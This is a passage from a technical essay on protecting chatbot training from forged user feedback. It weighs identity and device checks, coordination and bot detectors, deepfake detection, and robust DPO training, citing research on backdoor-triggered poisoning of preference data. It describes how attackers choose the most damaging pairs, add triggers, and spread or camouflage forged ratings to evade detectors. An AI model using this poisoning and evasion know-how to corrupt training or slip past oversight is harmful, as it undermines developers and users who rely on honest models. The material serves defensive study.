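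A company that accepted only signed video would have very little feedback to train on, because few recordings carry a signature. Goedecke, a blogger, cites an estimate from the image-analysis site FotoForensics that about 600 of the 900,000 images it processes each year have C2PA data, and that nearly all of those 600 are AI-generated. He writes that the Pixel 10 is the only phone whose camera signs photos by default.

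Signed capture also works poorly with on-device processing. The company needs the original video to recalculate the hash, so it can't check the signature if the phone sends only expression features. Attestation of the software that calculates the features would suit that design better.

Researchers have proposed marking fakes as well as signing genuine recordings. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft, evaluate signed provenance, invisible watermarks and fingerprinting. A watermark in AI-generated video could expose a forger, unless the forger used software that adds no watermark.

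### Three attacks against the four checks

The table compares how each of these checks, used alone, would affect a network of bots that tap hearts, a synthetic face fed into the software, and people who smile for pay.

| Check | Bot network | Injected synthetic face | Paid people who act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA or phone code | Small extra cost | Small extra cost | Almost no effect |
| One account per verified person | Stops accounts without a bought or stolen identity | Limits the number of accounts | Limits the reactions from each person |
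| Liveness detection | Stops bots only if reactions require a face | May detect the fake, but tests of masks and photos don't show how often | No effect |
| Attestation | Requires genuine devices | Blocks video from a virtual camera | No effect |
| Signed capture | No effect on taps | Rejects video without a camera's signature | No effect |

Limiting each verified person to one account would do the most damage to the bot network, because its operator could no longer create accounts with a script and would need a new identity for each one.

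Stopping synthetic faces takes both liveness detection and either attestation or signed capture. Attestation or signed capture can keep injected video out, but a forger can still play the same video on a screen in front of a genuine camera. Liveness detection catches this kind of presentation attack fairly well if the edge of the screen is visible. Without attestation, though, injected video can get past liveness detection, as Carta described. If a company used both checks, the forger would need a fake that passes liveness detection through a real camera, or would have to hire people.

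People paid to fake reactions would pass every check, because they are real and present, and their phones and recordings are unaltered. Only a limit on reactions per person gets in the way. At the imaginary worker's rate of 2 cents per reaction, 1,000 reactions cost $20. If the company counts only ten reactions from each person, the attacker needs 100 workers instead of one. At an assumed $2 to recruit each worker, the total rises from about $22 to $220, which is still cheap for a company or a government. The attacker's larger problem may be keeping the plan secret when 100 people know about it.

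### Origin and sincerity

All four checks concern where a reaction came from, but training depends on whether the person actually liked the answer. Two women might smile at the same answer, one because she likes it and the other to earn 2 cents. If both have valid accounts, phones that send equally good attestations, and correctly signed recordings, a check that uses only this evidence has to treat them alike, however accurate it becomes.

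Attestation and liveness detection can rule out some ways of forging a reaction (F = 1 in the formula for implicit feedback), but they don't measure whether the person was satisfied (Y*). When an actor smiles on request, the reaction is forged (F = 1) even though all the equipment worked correctly.

Feedback with no proof of origin can still be sincere. Most anonymous users who tap a heart presumably mean it, so a company that discards unverified reactions loses good data along with the bad.

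### The case for and against identity checks

The main argument for identity checks is that an attacker can buy phone verifications for cents but can't easily produce more people. Identity checks also make bans more effective, because a banned forger can't come back under a new name, and they make prosecution easier when an attacker uses real identities. Michael Smith's fake listeners had invented names, and a working document check would have made them harder to register.

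Identity checks carry substantial privacy risks. A company that collected documents and face scans would have a database that thieves could steal, and people can't change their faces the way they change a password. NIST requires identity services to obtain explicit consent before using biometrics and to publish how long they keep the data and how they delete it. These rules reduce the risk, but a company avoids it entirely by never collecting the data. Personhood credentials come closer to that, since only the issuer needs to see a document. The chatbot company would still have the conversation, though, and what people type can reveal who they are.

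Some honest people would be unable to pass these checks. NIST says that people who may need help proving their identity include those with disabilities, older people, homeless people, children, and anyone without a bank account or the right documents. Liveness checks can exclude more people. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports ID R&D's observation that most active systems in an earlier government test rejected older users significantly more often. ID R&D sells a passive system and so has an interest in saying this, but it is plausible for tests that require people to follow instructions quickly. If these groups are excluded, the model would also learn less about what they want.

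Many more people might be able to pass an identity check but decline. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage may not want to show a passport to rate the answer. These refusals could make poisoning worse, because a check lowers the forged share of feedback only if it removes a larger fraction of the forgeries than of the honest reactions. Suppose a company receives 100,000 honest reactions and 1,000 forged ones, so about 1% are forged. It then adds a check that stops 90% of the forgeries, but only 5% of honest users agree to it. That leaves 5,000 honest reactions and 100 forged ones, which doubles the forged share to about 2%.

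The number of forgeries has still fallen by 90%, which may matter more than their share when the forged claim is about something honest users never mention. If many users would contradict the claim, losing 95,000 honest reactions could do more harm than removing 900 forgeries does good.

Mandatory identity checks for all chatbot users therefore seem hard to justify as a defence against poisoning. They would burden honest users most, and a well-funded attacker could hire people instead. It is easier to defend requiring a personhood credential only from people who want their reactions to count in training, while leaving the chatbot open to anonymous users. Nobody would lose access, and a bot network would need a credential for every account whose reactions it wanted counted. But the volunteers might have different tastes from other users, and the company would have to measure the difference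 before using their preferences to train a model for everyone.

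## Detecting coordinated or synthetic feedback

Identity and device checks can't show whether a person meant a reaction, but an attack that needs hundreds of reactions may leave a pattern in the data. Account detectors examine one account or session at a time, and rely on forgers behaving differently from ordinary users. Group detectors compare accounts, and rely on those under common control picking the same targets or acting at similar times. Data detectors examine the training examples rather than the users, and rely on false examples looking unusual or having an unusual effect on the model.

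### False alarms when forgeries are rare

All of these detectors have to find a few forgeries among many honest reactions. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 reactions is forged, and that a detector catches 90% of the forged ones and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 100,000 reactions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

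Of the detector's 1,089 alarms, 90 are correct, so its precision is about 8%. Its recall is 90%, because it catches 90 of the 100 forgeries. Catching all 100 would raise its precision to only 9%. For half its alarms to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 genuine reactions.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the company does with the alarms. If it bans the flagged users, it punishes about 11 honest people for every forger. If it only leaves the flagged reactions out of training, it loses 1% of its genuine data and removes 90% of the forgeries, which is worthwhile. But this assumes the false alarms fall on honest users at random, not mostly on one group.

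### Judging one account at a time

*TRACE-Bot* (April 2026) describes a detector for social media accounts run by language models. It combines an account's profile, its sequence of posts and replies, and two estimates of how likely its text is to be machine-written. The detector's precision and recall were both above 95% on two public datasets.

Such detectors do much worse against bots that adapt. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 recruited people and 80 bots trained by reinforcement learning to spread an opinion without getting caught. The researchers tested existing detectors that had not been trained on data from this campaign, and combined the participants' reports of suspicious accounts.

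The last column of the table is a calculation of what each precision would become if only 1 in 1,000 accounts were fake and the error rates stayed the same:

| Detector | Test accounts | Share of fakes in the test | Precision | Recall | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Bot | Fox8-23 dataset | 50% | 98% | 99% | 5% |
| TRACE-Bot | BotSim-24 dataset | 50% | 96% | over 99% | 2% |
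| BotBuster, an existing detector | Adaptive bots | about 51% | 56% | 60% | 0.1% |
| Participants' combined reports | Adaptive bots | about 51% | 67% | 51% | 0.2% |

Two of the shares of fake accounts are inferred from the reported results. About two thirds of the accounts in BotSim-24 are fake, and *TRACE-Bot* describes a test set with the same proportion, but its scores match a test of 200 fake and 200 real accounts. La Gatta and colleagues describe a test on all 305 accounts, 26% of them fake, but a detector that flagged every account had a precision of 51%, which is only possible if about half the accounts in the test were fake. The result for human reports is somewhat inflated because the researchers gave more weight to people who had done well in the same experiment.

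TRACE-Bot's high scores may not carry over to chatbot feedback either. On BotSim-24, it classified 99% of accounts correctly using the profile alone, slightly more than with all its inputs, but only 55% using the sequence of posts and replies alone. A chatbot account has little public profile, so a company would have to rely mainly on behaviour. An older detector in the same comparison had 91% precision on Fox8-23 but 43% on BotSim-24, so a good result on one set of bots is weak evidence that a detector will work on another.

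The detectors performed much better after La Gatta and colleagues retrained them on part of the experiment's data, which included the new bots. One detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. A company can retrain its detectors this way only after it has identified some of the forgers.

### Finding groups that act together

Social networks have looked for coordinated accounts for more than a decade. Facebook used CopyCatch to find sets of accounts that liked the same pages at about the same time. SynchroTrap, from 2014, also caught groups that were only loosely synchronised. In one month it uncovered 1,156 campaigns and more than two million accounts, according to *The Art of Social Bots* (2019). FRAUDAR, another early system, looked for a set of accounts and a set of items with unusually many links between them.

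These methods find accounts that act alike, but honest people also act alike by chance. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, therefore start by asking how likely two independent accounts would be to act so close together. A small invented example shows the steps. Five accounts each give one thumbs-up to an answer about each of three products, at some time between 9:00 and 19:00:

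| Account | Product X | Product Y | Product Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 | 13:30 | 16:11 |
| 2 | 10:05 | 13:34 | 16:09 |
| 3 | 10:04 | 13:31 | 16:14 |
| 4 | 10:03 | 18:20 | 12:40 |
| 5 | 15:45 | 09:50 | 11:10 |

The detector first measures the gap between two accounts on each product. If both had picked their times at random from the 600 minutes, the chance of a gap of g minutes or less would be

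1 − (1 − g/600)².

It then combines the three chances with Fisher's method. This multiplies them to get q and corrects for the fact that a product of several chances is always small. For three items, the combined chance is

p = q × (1 + L + L²/2), where L = −ln q.

| Pair | Gaps in minutes | Chance for each product | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3, 4, 2 | 1.0%, 1.3%, 0.7% | 0.01% |
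| 1 and 4 | 1, 290, 211 | 0.3%, 73%, 58% | 4% |
| 4 and 5 | 342, 510, 90 | 82%, 98%, 28% | 81% |

Account 4 rated product X within two minutes of accounts 1, 2 and 3, but this looks like a coincidence once the detector includes the other two products. Accounts 1, 2 and 3 rated each of the three products at nearly the same time. Even so, a combined chance of 0.01% doesn't prove that a pair is coordinated, because a service with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million pairs, and about 5,000 of them would look this suspicious by luck. The last step is therefore to search for a larger group in which most pairs have low combined chances.

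How easily coordination can be detected depends heavily on how chance is defined. If a news report about product X had come out at 10:00, many honest users might have asked about it and rated the answer within minutes. Iannucci and colleagues compared four definitions on 26 known influence operations, treating each kind of action, such as reposting or sharing a link, separately. According to their theory, detection should be easy in 84% of these cases under the simplest definition, but in only 36% under one that allows for sudden popularity.

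They also worked out how strong the coordination must be for detection to be possible at all. Each pair gets the score −ln p − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts and is 8 to 9 for the pairs among accounts 1, 2 and 3. For k coordinated accounts among n, when k is small compared with n, no test is reliable if the group's average score is below about

√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)).

With 100 forgers among 100,000 accounts, the group can't be found if the average score across all pairs of forgers is below 0.37. For example, if one pair in 30 rates the same things and scores 9, while the other pairs score zero, the average is 0.3 and the group can't be found. The limit is approximate when so many pairs have nothing in common. Checking every possible set of 100 accounts would take far too long, and the two fast methods in the study need an average of about 3.2.

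On the 26 real operations, the best median F1 score for a single kind of action was 0.62, even though the method had been told how many accounts to look for. The search also found an unusually dense group in nearly every network, whether or not that group was the operation. When the researchers combined all kinds of action, only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the typical group it returned belonged to the operation, depending on how they defined chance. A dense cluster is therefore a reason to investigate, but poor evidence of an attack by itself.

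### Campaigns written by language models

Language models make it easy for a group of accounts to say the same thing in different words. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, hid fictional campaigns among up to 195 real channels on the messaging service Telegram. Most campaigns had ten fake channels, about 5% of the total, and a language model wrote all their posts. The researchers then ran detectors that look for different signals:

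| Signal | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect on copied posts | No better than chance on reworded posts |
| Shared links | Perfect when posts had the same link | Uninformative without links |
| Timing | Ranked fakes above real channels 95–97% of the time when they posted within five minutes | About 50% when they posted over six hours |
| Similar meaning | At least 87% of the top suspects were fake at four campaign posts a day | 3–10% of the top ten were fake at one vague post a day |

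Comparing meaning detected a busy campaign even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, so rewording and translation alone did not hide it. Campaigns were harder to detect when they posted less often. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest quiet campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels. With ten fake channels and 195 real ones, that means about 8 correct alarms and 32 false ones.

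The false alarms were also very uneven. In that campaign, the detector flagged about 30% of the channels that aggregate open-source intelligence or promote alternative views of geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same sources look coordinated because their posts are similar. A chatbot company could likewise wrongly flag students in one class who ask about the same homework and like the same explanation.

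Group detectors need adjustment before they can work on chatbot feedback, because two users rarely rate the same answer. The company would first have to sort answers by topic or claim. It would also have to be careful when comparing the text of the answers, since one model wrote them all. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a similar problem when they replaced the real channels with simulated ones. The simulated channels' posts were about 40 times more alike by the detector's measure, and every detector failed. Users' prompts would probably be more informative, unless a language model wrote those too.

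Some real operations are less careful than this. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) analyses 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, which published 495 million posts in under two years. Simple detectors are still worth running against such operations. But researchers can only study accounts that somebody has found, so known operations are probably cruder than average.

### Looking for poison in the training data

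A detector that examines the data could work even if every account looked normal. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports the most thorough test of this idea on preference data. The researchers started with 42,537 pairs of answers from a public dataset that teaches models to be harmless. They poisoned a pair by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. In the backdoor version, they also added a trigger to the end of the prompt.

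Some attacks poisoned pairs at random. For the most effective one, the team first trained a model on the clean data with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. They then calculated how much more strongly this model favoured the preferred answer in each pair than it had before training, and poisoned the pairs with the largest increases. The model had learned the honest preference best from these pairs, so swapping the two answers contradicts that preference most. A third kind of attack chose pairs whose gradients, the directions in which they push the model's weights, were closest to the average.

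GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data, with the trigger present:

| Share of pairs poisoned | Number of pairs | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | about 212 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | about 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
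| 5% | about 2,130 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

With a trigger, about 212 selected pairs did as much damage as 1,700 random ones. The attack was far harder without a trigger. Even with selected pairs, an attacker had to poison 25% of the data to match the effect of poisoning 50% at random, and Pathmanathan and colleagues call poisoning that much data impractical.

The attacker in this study could edit prompts, swap labels and train a clean model on the same data. That is closer to a dishonest contractor than to the user in *LLM Hypnosis*, who can only rate answers. The most useful pairs also depend on the model. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs in common, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

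The team then tried to find the poison with methods that work on image classifiers:

- Spectral filtering takes the model's internal representation of each example, finds the direction in which these vary most, and removes the examples furthest along it. In image classifiers, a trigger becomes such a strong sign of the wrong label that poisoned images stand out. The language model's representations showed no such separation, even with 5% of the data poisoned. One possible reason is that a language model has no short list of labels for the trigger to point to.
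- Gradient clustering groups examples by how they push the weights and removes small, isolated groups. The poisoned pairs were spread across the large clusters together with the clean ones. The few clusters that were mostly poison had between one and five examples each.
- Removing the 10% of examples with the highest loss should catch those that the model finds hardest to fit. It missed most of the poison in all three attacks, perhaps because a consistent trigger makes swapped pairs easy to learn.
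- Removing the examples with the lowest loss caught 60% of the poison in the attack that chose pairs by the clean model's preferences, but little of it in the other two.

The team had poisoned 5% of the data, so removing 60% of the poisoned pairs would still leave about 850. That is four times as many as the 212 that were enough to make the model noticeably more harmful. The developer would also have to know which attack to expect, since removing low-loss examples does little against the others.

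Detectors based on reward scores have done poorly on image models too. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studies poisoned preferences in text-to-image training, these detectors caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs while flagging 5% of the clean ones. Flagging 5% of pairs at random would have caught 5% of the poisoned ones.

Developers can also estimate how much each training example changes the model's performance on data they trust. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) found this promising for removing noisy human preferences before training a reward model. But the calculation took so much compute that the researchers used only one small dataset, and they were looking for honest mistakes. The method can also detect only harm that shows up on the trusted data, so it may miss the poison if none of the trusted examples mention the forged claim or contain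 the trigger.

### Detecting synthetic faces and mouse movement

If the feedback is video, a company can also try to detect whether software generated it. Current detectors often fail on unfamiliar fakes. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, 70% of them AI-generated or AI-edited, after simulating the compression that reposting causes. With the threshold set to flag 1% of real videos, the best detector caught 14% of the fakes. If 1 in 1,000 videos were fake, about 1.4% of the videos it flagged would be fake.

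Compression and unfamiliar generators each made detectors less accurate. Before compression, the detector that caught the most fakes ranked a random fake above a random real video 93% of the time, but within five rounds of compression this fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. On the same measure, another detector fell from 74% on an older benchmark to 63% on the new videos, even before compression. Ordinary camera faults, such as autofocus that keeps readjusting, also raised one detector's false alarm rate by 39 percentage points, so real people using cheap webcams in dark rooms could be flagged as fake.

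These results are probably too pessimistic for a feedback channel. The videos included war and crime footage, whereas a company would mostly see one face in front of a webcam and could receive the video directly instead of after several reposts. Detectors trained on faces do better in some tests. *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling* (2026) reports 94% accuracy on one unfamiliar face-forgery dataset and 89% on another, made up of deepfakes from the internet. But in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a face-forgery detector ranked fakes above real videos about 82% of the time on unfamiliar footage with light compression and 64% with heavy compression. *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (2026) found that its detector almost always recognised real video but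 consistently did poorly on fakes from new generators.

Developers can close much of this gap by training on the new fakes. After such training, almost all the detectors in *SynthForensics* (2026) rated a fake video as more likely to be fake than a real one 96% to 99% of the time on one test set. This training helps against popular software, which developers can download and learn from, but helps less against a forger who builds a private generator.

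Mouse detectors have had less realistic tests. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) used 5,000 artificial bot sessions because real ones with reliable labels are scarce. In 35% of them the bot never moved the mouse, and in another 35% it moved in crude, efficient lines. The researchers drew the sessions from statistical distributions they had chosen, so the test measures how well a detector finds bots that behave as they assumed. On phones, generated touch and motion data in *ActReal* (2026) got past detection 71% of the time, compared with at most 27% for earlier generators.

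### What is hard for an attacker to hide

Sellers of fake engagement have been adapting to detectors for years. *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017) found that some operators of fake Facebook likes escaped group detection by liking seemingly random pages and not acting in lockstep. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) showed that spreading the work across more accounts also defeats FRAUDAR and similar methods. On the code-sharing site GitHub, fake accounts also give stars to popular projects, presumably to hide the ones they give to paying customers, according to *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024). Attackers can also pay real people instead of using fake accounts.

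Blending in with real users makes an attack slower or more expensive. An account that uses nine out of ten reactions as cover contributes only one to the attack, so the attacker needs ten times as many reactions in total. However well each account blends in, the forged reactions still have to favour the same thing, or they would cancel out.

Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, first compare a product's ratings in each period with its usual ratings, without looking at individual accounts. They subtract the difference that chance alone would produce, then add the result to the score of every account that rated the product in that period. Forgers who work on several attacks should build up higher scores than honest users, who only sometimes rate a product during an attack.

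Guo and colleagues added artificial forgers to real Amazon reviews. When they spread the forged ratings over the most accounts, the method ranked a forger above an ordinary reviewer 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. When they spread the same forged ratings over fewer accounts, the figure rose to 80%. The method can't identify forgers who use each account once, so it is weaker when accounts are easy to get. This is another argument for checks that make accounts harder to get, because attackers then have a reason to reuse the ones they have.

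The shared effect is easiest to see on subjects that few people ask about. Suppose a topic normally gets 100 ratings a week, 70% of them positive, and an attacker adds 200 positive ones. The number of ratings triples and the positive share rises to 90%. On a topic with 100,000 ratings a week, the same attack would raise the share from 70% to 70.06%, which is less than its normal weekly variation. Obscure claims are the easiest to teach a model this way, but the attack is also easiest to spot on them, since even a few hundred ratings about wags would be unusual in the log.

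The company still has to work out which topics to investigate. If it tracked 100,000 topics and investigated every one whose approval rose by more than three standard deviations, it would expect about 135 false alarms a week from chance alone, and more from product launches and news. An attacker who rewarded a tone of voice instead of a claim could also spread the ratings over every topic, so that no single topic's approval rose noticeably.

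## Training methods and release checks that limit forged feedback

Some forged feedback will get past any check on accounts, devices or data, so a company also needs to limit its effect on the model. The company can cap how much each account contributes, train in ways that tolerate false labels, compare ratings with other evidence, and test each new model before release.

### Caps on each account

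The simplest limit is a cap on how many training examples the company takes from one account, which Bursztein recommended after the attacks on Gmail. An attacker then needs

accounts = forged examples / cap.

Without a cap on ratings per account, one account could supply all 200 of the forged ratings in the wag experiment. A cap of five would force the attacker to use 40 accounts, which would cost €3.44 at the 8.6 euro cents that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found for a fake Facebook account. Facebook immediately suspended the accounts that the team tried to create automatically, but sellers still offered accounts for a few cents.

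Choosing each account's five examples at random makes the attack somewhat harder. If the attacker hides each false rating among nine ordinary ones, an account contributes half a false example on average, so the attacker needs 400 accounts, which still cost only €34.40.

A cap therefore helps only where accounts are hard to get. If the company allowed three accounts per $100 phone, an attacker who wanted 40 accounts would need 14 phones, or $1,400. If it required a different person behind each account, the attacker would have to recruit 40 people. With the cap, the company also loses 45 of the 50 ratings that an enthusiastic honest user provides.

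### Influence that users have to earn

A fixed cap treats a new account the same as one with years of useful ratings. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe an alternative from 2007 called the influence limiter. A recommender predicts how much a particular person will like an item, and adjusts the prediction whenever somebody else rates the item. Once that person rates it too, the software can calculate whether each earlier rating made the prediction better or worse. Raters gain credit for improvements and lose it for errors. The most damage an account's next rating can do is

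credit earned so far + c/n,

where n is the number of fake accounts the designer wants to withstand and c is the total damage the designer will accept. A new account has no credit, so it can do at most c/n of damage, and n new accounts can do at most c.

This limit also holds back honest newcomers. Suppose, for simplicity, that each good rating earns an account as much credit as it had at stake, which doubles its limit. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, an account starts at 0.001 and needs ten good ratings to reach 1. If the designer wants to withstand a million fake accounts, an account needs 20. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most with the logarithm of n/c, and that any method with the same guarantee must lose about that much in the worst case. A recommender that could withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would therefore have to ignore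 every rater, which would make it useless.

The limiter suits chatbots less well than recommenders. It compares each rating with a later verdict, which a chatbot company would have to get from trusted raters or some other source. It also limits only net damage, so a forger could earn credit by rating recipes and jokes honestly, then use it all to promote one false claim. That trade may be acceptable for film recommendations, but in a chatbot, better recipes and jokes don't make up for false advice about a medicine.

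Another approach is to estimate each person's preferences separately and take the median. If four people give some quality a weight of 1 and a fifth claims a weight of 100, the average is 20.8 but the median is still 1. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the worst case one dishonest rater can make an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. It also proves that with k raters, a method that removes every incentive to lie can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible result. As a compromise, the paper's median method leaves a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each person supplies more data.

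The method assumes that a fixed group of raters each judge many examples and that rewards are a weighted sum of known features. Most chatbot users rate too rarely for a company to estimate their individual preferences. The median also fails once Sybil accounts outnumber honest ones, which may not take many accounts on a subject that few people rate.

### Correcting for random mistakes

Developers have long known that some preference labels are wrong, because annotators misread answers or click the wrong button. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the DPO loss to correct for this:

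L_corrected = [(1 − ε) × L(as labelled) − ε × L(swapped)] / (1 − 2ε)

L(as labelled) is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair, and L(swapped) is the loss with the winner and loser exchanged. ε is the probability that a label is wrong. The method assumes that labels flip at random, that ε is the same for every label and below one half, and that the developer knows its value. Under those conditions, the second term cancels, on average, what the wrong labels add, so the corrected loss equals the loss on clean data.

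The correction works well when its assumption holds. The team trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 with the correction, the same as with clean labels, and 0.88 with plain DPO.

A forger doesn't flip labels at random. Suppose the developer sets ε to 10%, but a share f of the labels on one subject is false. Averaging the corrected loss over those labels shows that it treats the false share as if it were

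(f − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

This gives zero if f is 10%, as intended, but 62.5% if f is 60% and 100% if f is 90%. The correction treats the minority of labels on each subject as mistakes, so it removes some honest labels where the forger supplies the majority. On a subject like wags, the forger may supply nearly all of them.

The correction also gives each forged pair more influence on training. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that it adds ε / (1 − 2ε) to the weight of every pair, whether or not the pair is labeled correctly. When ε is 30%, this adds 0.75. As the model adopts the preference, a pair's weight falls from 1.25 to about 0.8, compared with a fall from 0.5 to 0.05 in plain DPO, so forged pairs keep much of their influence long after the model has learned them.

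### Guarantees against chosen corruption

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defense against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. In simple models that score an answer as a weighted sum of its features, swapping the winner and loser of a pair changes the training signal by a fixed amount that depends only on how different the two answers are. The developer of such a model can therefore calculate before training how much damage each pair could do, without knowing which labels are false. If at most K labels are false, the method deletes the K pairs that could do the most damage.

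The guarantee limits how far the trained model can be from one trained on all the data with honest labels. It holds whichever K labels are flipped, but the limit can be loose, and the guarantee doesn't mean the method always beats plain DPO.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 pairs of Reddit comments and flipped 30% of the labels. The models only ranked existing answers, using features from a frozen text encoder. The table shows how much each model's preferences over 100 candidate answers differed from the clean model's, where 0 means no difference. The drift penalty discourages the model from moving away from its starting point.

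| Method | No attack | Random flips | Most influential pairs flipped | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Drift penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and drift penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The noise correction was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones, even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate. Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it deletes. In the targeted attack, which pushed the model towards preferences the attacker had chosen, trimming deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs and, used alone, did slightly worse than no defence. Most of the improvement against this attack came from the drift penalty.

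The penalty also slows honest learning. In a smaller test on three datasets with only 5% of the labels flipped, the combined method ended up 2 to 2.6 times as far from the clean model as plain DPO did. An attack through user feedback would probably involve less than 5% of the data, so a company could easily lose more from this defence than from the attack.

Other guarantees are theoretical. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) covers both reward models and DPO, and allows for corruption both while people produce the data and while the company collects it. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes an attacker can alter a share ε of the data in any way. One of its error bounds grows with √ε, so cutting the forged share from 4% to 1% would only halve that bound.

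Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a system that keeps learning from new comparisons, at most C of them false. Over K comparisons, its total loss compared with the best possible behaviour is roughly at most

a√K + bC,

where a and b don't depend on K or C. If C stays at 200 while K grows, the average harm per comparison shrinks towards zero. But this is an average over everything the system does. A chatbot that was wrong only about wags would have a tiny average loss, so a guarantee of this kind could hold even though the attack had succeeded.

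### Splitting the data and voting

The only one of these guarantees tested on models that write text comes from Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They split the training data into separate parts, trained one model on each, and had the models vote on every token of the answer. A forged example can affect only the model trained on its part. In the worst case it moves one vote from the leading token to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The result is therefore safe from k changed examples if

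lead ≥ 2k + 1.

With 20 models, the largest possible lead is 20 votes, which protects against nine changed examples. The team applied this method to OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B, trained with DPO. Against nine changes, the method guaranteed the first token of the answer for 10% to 46% of prompts, or 42% to 62% with a run-off between the leading tokens. Even with the run-off, the guarantee covered only about one token on average.

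Protecting against 200 forged ratings would take at least 401 models. In a separate experiment with 500 small models, a response took 150 seconds on one graphics card instead of 0.3, though running the models in parallel would be faster. A company could reduce the number of models by putting all of an account's feedback in the same part of the training data, because the guarantee would then cover a number of forged accounts rather than a number of forged ratings. With a cap of five examples per account, 40 accounts could supply the 200 ratings, and 81 models could be enough to protect against them if all the models agreed.

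Voting worked better in practice than the guarantee suggests. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to promote chosen subjects, such as Tesla and immigration. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but never more than 5.7% of the time against 20 voting models. With that much poisoned data, every part presumably contained some, so the guarantee didn't apply. Voting may still have helped because each model was trained on only a twentieth of the forged examples. That would fit the evidence that the number of forged examples matters more than their share of the data.

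### Comparing ratings with other evidence

A company can also check whether other signals agree with the ratings. Meta based its separate safety and helpfulness rewards on annotators' judgements, which forged hearts can't change. But *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* explains that each reward had its own set of prompts. The safety reward scored answers to hostile prompts, and the Love reward scored answers to ordinary ones, so the safety reward would not have checked the answers that forged hearts influenced. A stricter design would score every answer with all three rewards. Even then, a safety reward would miss a harmless-looking falsehood, such as an invented animal, and a helpfulness reward would miss one that the annotators believed.

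Trusted raters could instead review a random sample of the answers that users praised. If 0.1% of the praised answers contain a forged claim, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one. A rater would still have to recognise the claim as false, which is easy for a wag but harder for a plausible headline about interest rates, unless the rater looks it up.

Surveys help because the company chooses whom to ask, so a forger can't volunteer. Surveys would probably expose sycophancy or annoying habits that earn quick approval, particularly if the company asks a week later. They would miss false claims that people believed, since misled users can still be satisfied. Sybil accounts would also receive some of the surveys, roughly in proportion to their number.

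The company behind a programming tool can check whether an accepted edit is still in the code days later. This exposes a forger who accepts a suggestion and then deletes it, but not one who leaves it in a throwaway project. It would also miss the insecure code from the wag experiments, because a program that doesn't verify a website's certificate still runs, and its owner has no obvious reason to change it.

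These signals protect against forgery only if they are harder to fake than the ratings. A script that sends fake heart reactions can also log in again the following week, so checking hearts against retention may not expose it. Meta's team also warns that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a model's answers.

### Testing a model before release

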